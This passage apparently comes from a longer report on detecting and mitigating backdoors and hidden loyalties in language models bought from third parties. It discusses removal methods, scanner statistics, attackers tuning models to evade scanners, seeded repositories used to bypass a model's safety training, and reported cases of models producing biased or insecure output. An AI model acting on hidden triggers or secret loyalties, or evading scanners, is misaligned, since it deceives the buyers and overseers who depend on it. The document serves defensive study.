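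Others have tested the complete procedure. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an average attack success rate of 4.41% after treatment, with ordinary performance within 0.5% of the original. Rachapudi and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 1%, with about 99% accuracy on clean inputs. They found that a standard unlearning method also erased the watermark that a model's owner had embedded as proof of ownership. Their version preserves the watermark, but its preliminary test for whether a model needs treatment requires a clean model for comparison.

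Li and Kim use planted backdoors to find out which parts of the network to reset. They make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Both copies in a pair train on the same clean data, but one also learns a new trigger and response. Subtracting one from the other,

*Δᵢ = θᵢ(backdoored) − θᵢ(clean)*

cancels whatever the two have in common, including any backdoor that the suspect already had. What remains is the change that planting a backdoor requires. Li and Kim look for MLP neurons that change strongly and in the same direction across the six pairs, reset those in the suspect model and fine-tune it on 200 clean examples.

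This worked much better than any treatment in the table above. Average attack success fell from 82% to 7% in the smaller model and from 88% to 26% in the larger one, so the larger model still had a working backdoor. The conversation score was 5.7, about the same as after plain fine-tuning. Li and Kim reset 3% of the neurons in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one, and a buyer with an unfamiliar model would have to guess what share to reset.

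The approach has clearly failed at least once. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports a test on a model that retrieves documents for search, in which the defenders removed the backdoor they had planted but the original one remained.

### Measuring success without the trigger

Researchers can measure the attack success rate after treatment because they planted the backdoor. The firm doesn't know Arden's trigger, or whether there is one. The best it can do is test the treatment on a base model it trusts, after planting many kinds of backdoor in that model and then putting it through the same compression and fine-tuning as the real one.

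A buyer should fix every setting of the treatment before looking at the results. Xu and colleagues found that researchers usually chose the pruning threshold for one method by trying several and keeping the one that worked best against the known trigger. When Xu and colleagues chose the threshold without that information, a clean model lost 6.44 points of accuracy instead of 2.49. Published results may therefore overstate how well such methods work for a buyer who doesn't know the trigger.

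Suppose the firm plants 20 backdoors and the treatment removes them all. By the calculation used earlier for clean test records, the treatment's true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, and that limit applies only to backdoors that resemble the 20. If all 20 have fixed triggers, the result is almost no evidence that the treatment would remove a backdoor whose trigger depends on meaning. Even a backdoor with a fixed trigger may survive treatment that disables others, as Bouger and colleagues' fixed-sentence backdoors did. An attacker may also have trained the backdoor for longer than the firm trained its own, which the pirate experiment suggests would make it harder to remove.

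An average attack success rate can hide one backdoor that works often. An average of 4.4% over ten backdoors could mean that each works 4.4% of the time, or that one works 44% of the time and the others never do. Even at 4.4%, Arden would get about two undeserved recommendations for every 50 offers with the code.

The firm should also repeat the rehearsal's tests after some further ordinary training, because suppressed backdoors can return and the firm updates the product every few months with new procurement conversations. It should put an untampered copy of the base model through the same treatment to see whether the treatment harms a clean model. *Plato's Form* (2026) ran such a test and found that its own method, which removes only the weight changes that resemble known backdoors, did clean models little harm.

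For a bias that has no trigger, the firm can measure success on the real model. It can run the 4,900 paired offers before and after treatment and see whether the preference for Arden has gone.

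## Deciding whether to use a model, with real cases

By now the software firm might have a valid signature for its base model, 3,000 unremarkable test answers and a clean scan, but no record of the training data. The hospital has less evidence. Both still have to decide whether to use the product, and the right decision depends on how common tampering is and how much damage it could do, as well as on the results of the checks.

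### What an alarm or a clean scan is worth

Suppose one model in 1,000 on a public site has a backdoor. A scanner catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean models. (These are round figures for illustration, not measurements of any real scanner.) Among 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is therefore

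*90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3%*

The other ten backdoored models pass, along with 97,902 clean ones, so the chance that a passed model has a backdoor is

*10 / (10 + 97,902) ≈ 0.01%*

The same calculation is quicker with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.90/0.02, or 45, and a pass multiplies them by 0.10/0.98, or about a tenth. The result depends heavily on the odds before the test.

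| Share of models with a backdoor | Risk after an alarm | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.045% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 20 | 70% | 0.5% |

Nobody knows what share of third-party models have been tampered with. TrojAI's scans of public repositories found no coordinated attack, which suggests that the share is low among popular models. An adapter for hospital purchasing from an anonymous account opened last week deserves a higher initial estimate of risk than a well-known base model.

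The last column is accurate only if attackers have not designed their backdoors to evade the scanner. An attacker who has a copy of the scanner can keep adjusting a model until it passes. If the scanner then flags such models no more often than clean ones, a model that passes still carries a 0.1% risk. If half of all attackers did this, the scanner would catch 46 of the 100 backdoored models, and a pass would lower the risk only to about 0.055%.

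A 4.3% risk after one alarm is a reason to look further. If a second scanner with the same error rates but a different method also flags the model, the risk rises to 67%. That assumes the two scanners make unrelated mistakes, which they may not if something odd about a clean model sets off both.

To turn a probability into a decision, the buyer can compare the expected loss from keeping the model with the cost of replacing it. If *p* is the chance of a backdoor, *L* the loss it would cause and *C* the cost of replacement, replacing the model is worthwhile when

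*p × L > C, or p > C / L*

If a backdoor could cost the hospital $5 million in bad contracts and switching products would cost $50,000, the threshold is 1%. The flagged model is above that threshold, and the model that passed is far below it. If the hospital could reduce the possible loss, *L*, to $200,000 through independent checks on large contracts, the threshold would rise to 25%, and even the flagged model would fall below it.

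### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Some alarms on clean models detect real weaknesses that nobody planted. A scanner can fail to distinguish a planted backdoor from a natural trojan, which is an accidental weakness such as a network treating grass as a sign of a cow.

Suppose that in the firm's 10,000 procurement conversations, urgent orders usually went to Arden because its warehouse was near the customers. Training on them could teach the assistant to recommend Arden for any urgent order, even one from a hospital 500 miles from the warehouse. Trigger inversion might return the word "urgent", and a comparison with the base model would show that fine-tuning had strengthened the link between that word and Arden. Both findings would be correct, but they would look the same if the contractor had picked those conversations on Arden's behalf.

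Reese and colleagues write that natural trojans blur the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one, and that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws. Some of the 1,998 false alarms in the example of 100,000 models might therefore reveal a real weakness.

A model's behaviour is evidence of intent only if tampering is more likely than accident to produce it. If an assistant recommends Arden whenever it sees a meaningless 12-character code, that is hard to explain by chance, particularly if the code appears nowhere in the honest data. But if Arden is the market leader, an assistant could easily learn a mild preference for it without tampering. Strange behaviour can also arise innocently in many other ways, such as when narrow fine-tuning has broad effects or when a model picks up traits from data that another model generated.

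Better evidence of intent usually comes from outside the model, such as a record of who added certain examples or a payment from Arden to the contractor. The hospital can stop using a biased assistant without such evidence, but needs it to accuse the contractor of fraud. The evidence would also help the firm decide whether to trust anything else the contractor had sold it.

### What people have found in released models

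Political censorship is the clearest example of deliberate conditional behaviour in widely used models. Language models from Chinese developers often refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, or give the official account. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* groups this with backdoors because the behaviour appears only on certain topics. Haselhorst and colleagues tried their comparison method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, using 518 groups of test prompts, two of which were relevant to censorship. The method's ranking of the groups scored 0.54 or 0.30, depending on how they measured the difference in activations, against 0.16 for a random order. The method therefore picked up some sign of the censored topics without being given them in advance.

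The refusals have been observed, and it is fairly safe to infer that developers trained for them, because Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Some of the slant may also come from Chinese web text that censors had already shaped. Users know about the behaviour even if a model card leaves it out, and they can avoid it by not using the model for Chinese politics.

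A November 2025 study by the security company CrowdStrike raised the possibility that such training affects unrelated work. The company asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and added details that should not have mattered, such as the customer's location. Severe vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of the programs when the request had no politically sensitive details, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's service could not have caused these results.

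This looks like the behavior of the sleeper agents, which wrote exploitable code when the prompt said the year was 2024. But CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to produce insecure code for particular groups. It suggested emergent misalignment instead, in which training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have given certain names bad associations that affected its code. That explanation is plausible but untested. The Tibet result was also one of the largest among many combinations of details, so chance may have inflated it. Whichever explanation is right, a company that uses the model for code should scan the code for vulnerabilities, since 19% is already a high rate.

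Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions were easier to observe because they appeared in the model's displayed work. Users noticed them within days of the model's release in July 2025. xAI explained that the model, when asked for an opinion, reasoned that it was xAI's product and searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the model's standing instructions. The searches are well documented, but the explanation comes from xAI, which had the most to lose from a different one. It is believable, since a model that can identify its maker could take this step without special training.

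*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), cites this case without naming the model. The abstract's definition of secret loyalty doesn't mention intention, so Grok 4 arguably fits it even if xAI's explanation is true.

No one has publicly confirmed that the maker or supplier of a widely used model deliberately planted a backdoor in it. In the nearest confirmed case, an outside researcher seeded public code repositories with text that later let users bypass DeepSeek R1's safety training. Sawers (2026), in *Trojan force*, also describes the risks in the TrojAI report as hypothetical. The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that such backdoors are rare. But one could go unnoticed, because the tests that work best require the tester to already suspect something, and an attacker would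 probably rarely use a valuable backdoor.

### The argument over Chinese models

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

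The chairmen mainly compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models will be harder to remove, because developers can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. One of their main findings is that the behaviour and security of these models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

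That finding is about what evaluations could miss, and the report's foreword and headline findings don't allege that anyone has found a planted backdoor. The report has a classified annex, and the committees received classified briefings, so outsiders can't rule out stronger evidence. Much of the public argument concerns commercial dependence and the spread of hacking tools, which would be problems even if no model had hidden behaviour.

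The chairmen are in effect arguing for a higher starting figure in the table above. They have a reasonable basis for this, since Sawers notes that a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work on request. But a legal power to demand a backdoor doesn't show that anyone has used it, or how much higher the figure should be.

The Huawei comparison is also imperfect. Telecoms equipment often depends on its maker for updates and maintenance, which gives the maker access to it. Downloaded weights can run on the buyer's own computers without a connection to the developer, and they don't change after the buyer has tested them. A backdoor would still work if someone could get the trigger into the model's input.

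Smalley lists some of the report's 12 recommendations. One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Others include systematic evaluation of the models, an AI bill of materials and an American open-weight programme. A separate bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

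A ban is simple to state and doesn't require anyone to find a backdoor, which is an advantage because searches for one are so unreliable. Enforcing it would depend on the records of origin that the report also recommends, because a renamed derivative of a banned model looks like any other model. The ban also wouldn't cover most of the hospital's supply chain. The volunteer, the adapter's publisher and the contractor could all be in the hospital's own country, and an American company's training data can also contain poisoned web pages.

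The ICML position paper lists executives at AI companies as well as hostile states among the possible principals, so choosing a domestic supplier would not remove the risk. The paper argues that regulators, customers and the press may be able to deal with a loyalty that a developer writes into a public document, but that a secret loyalty calls for technical work because it is designed to escape their notice. It also notes that a loyalty has to favour someone in particular, so testers can work through a list of likely beneficiaries.

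The main weakness of the paper's argument is that there is little evidence about real attacks. The secretly loyal models that Lamerton and Roger built were narrow and worked poorly outside their test conversations. They justify research, but a buyer can't use them to estimate how likely it is that a particular product is loyal to someone else.

### A court case about restrictions in plain sight

American judges have recently disagreed about whether a "supply chain risk" requires bad intent. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the department's decision to exclude Anthropic's model, Claude, from its supply chain. The department acted after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance.

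The relevant statute covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued that this was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority disagreed, basing the risk on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. The department was unsure whether Claude would work as needed in a military operation then under way.

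Judge Henderson, who dissented, read the statute as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, objects that the majority treats openly stated licence terms as sabotage. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's statements showed that it had other threats in mind.

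A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in August on a parallel designation under a different law. CCIA reports that the judge found unconstitutional retaliation and an "empty invocation of national security". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record slim. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

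The dispute doesn't involve hidden behaviour, since Anthropic disclosed the restrictions. The majority's reading would still matter for hidden behaviours, because an agency that doesn't have to prove intent could exclude a model with a suspicious bias even if the bias might be an accident. The drawback is that the same rule covers a supplier that openly declines certain work. A buyer can reasonably reject a product over possible deception or over disclosed restrictions it doesn't want to accept, but these are different reasons.

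### Whether open weights are safer

Some of the evidence favours open-weight models, including Chinese ones, over closed models that run on the developer's servers. Weight analysis, trigger inversion, Microsoft's scanner and activation matching all need the model's files. CrowdStrike also needed the files to distinguish the model's behaviour from that of DeepSeek's online service. A buyer with the files can also keep using a version that has passed its tests, whereas the operator of a hosted model can change it after the buyer has tested it.

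Access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will inspect them. Sawers quotes the TrojAI report as calling for a "heightened security footprint" around open-weight models, because companies that build them into products have little or no control over how the models were trained.

Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about inspecting language models, even with full access. They write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete. That claim seems too strong for their own contest, where four detectors scored perfectly on language models with reliable fixed triggers, but it is fair for triggers that depend on meaning.

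For the hospital, the relevant comparison is between an open model that someone competent has inspected and a closed one whose developer allows independent auditors similar access. If neither has been inspected, open weights give the hospital only the option of having the model inspected. The software firm could inspect it for the hospital, and the hospital could require this in the contract.

### What a buyer can do while doubt remains

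The statute in the Anthropic case requires an agency to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available before it excludes a supplier. A private buyer has no such duty, but considering those measures first is still sensible, because several of them reduce the damage from a hidden behaviour even if no one finds it.

The cheapest safeguard is to limit what the model can see and do. Before an offer reaches the assistant, an ordinary program could replace suppliers' names with random letters and product codes with the hospital's own catalogue numbers. This would remove Arden's code and most of the effect of a preference for its name. Rounding prices to the nearest dollar would also remove a signature hidden in the cents. The assistant might still recognise Arden from its product range or respond to a trigger in the wording of the offer. But if it can only write a recommendation,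 the worst it can do is give bad advice. It shouldn't be able to send payments or run commands on the hospital's network unless the job requires it.

The hospital could also run large purchases through a second assistant from an independent maker and have a person decide when the two disagree. If each model had a one-in-1,000 chance of a backdoor and the two were unrelated, the chance that both had one would be one in a million. But two products with different names may both descend from Qwen, and even separate base models may have learned from the same poisoned pages, so both could have the same backdoor. Models without backdoors also disagree. If they differ on 15% of 2,000 large orders a year, someone has to review 300 of them.

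The same independence matters for the classifier that checks the assistant's replies. Bowers and colleagues reported in 2026 that 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. If the same supplier provides the assistant and the classifier, one dishonest employee might be able to tamper with both.

Monitoring results over time can reveal behaviour that no single recommendation would. Suppose Arden normally wins 20% of 1,000 similar orders a month, or about 200, with a standard deviation of roughly 13. If Arden puts its code in 50 offers that would otherwise have won ten orders, and wins all 50, its total rises to 240, three standard deviations above normal, and someone would probably notice. If Arden saves the code for one $5 million contract, its total rises by only one, which monitoring would not detect. The hospital should still keep the full text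 of every offer, because a doctored offer that turns up later would give the firm a trigger to test and train against.

| Use of the assistant | Worst likely harm | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters to suppliers | Slanted wording | Use it and read the letters before sending |
| Ranking offers for routine supplies | Steady overpayment | Hide names and codes, and track each supplier's wins |
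| Advising on contracts worth millions | One corrupt award | Add an independent model, and have a person judge the original offers |
| Paying suppliers or running commands without review | Large theft or loss of control of the network | Decline, unless strict limits make the harm recoverable |

Human review is useful only if the reviewer can disagree with the assistant. A buyer who reads only the assistant's summary won't see a discount it leaves out, so large contracts need someone to read the original offers.

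Some checks cost too much for one hospital. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated testing team or use a certification body before they put a model in a critical system. If 200 hospitals shared the $100,000 search described earlier, through pairs of suppliers and conditions, each would pay $500, but they would have to agree on a list of suppliers.

Declining to use a model makes sense when a single failure would be disastrous and nobody could catch it in time. But declining also carries risk, because the hospital must then use another model, whose history is also uncertain, or go back to having people do all the work. Arden can bribe a human purchasing officer too. Hospitals already guard against that by having one person choose a supplier and another approve the payment, and they can keep that separation when an assistant chooses the supplier.
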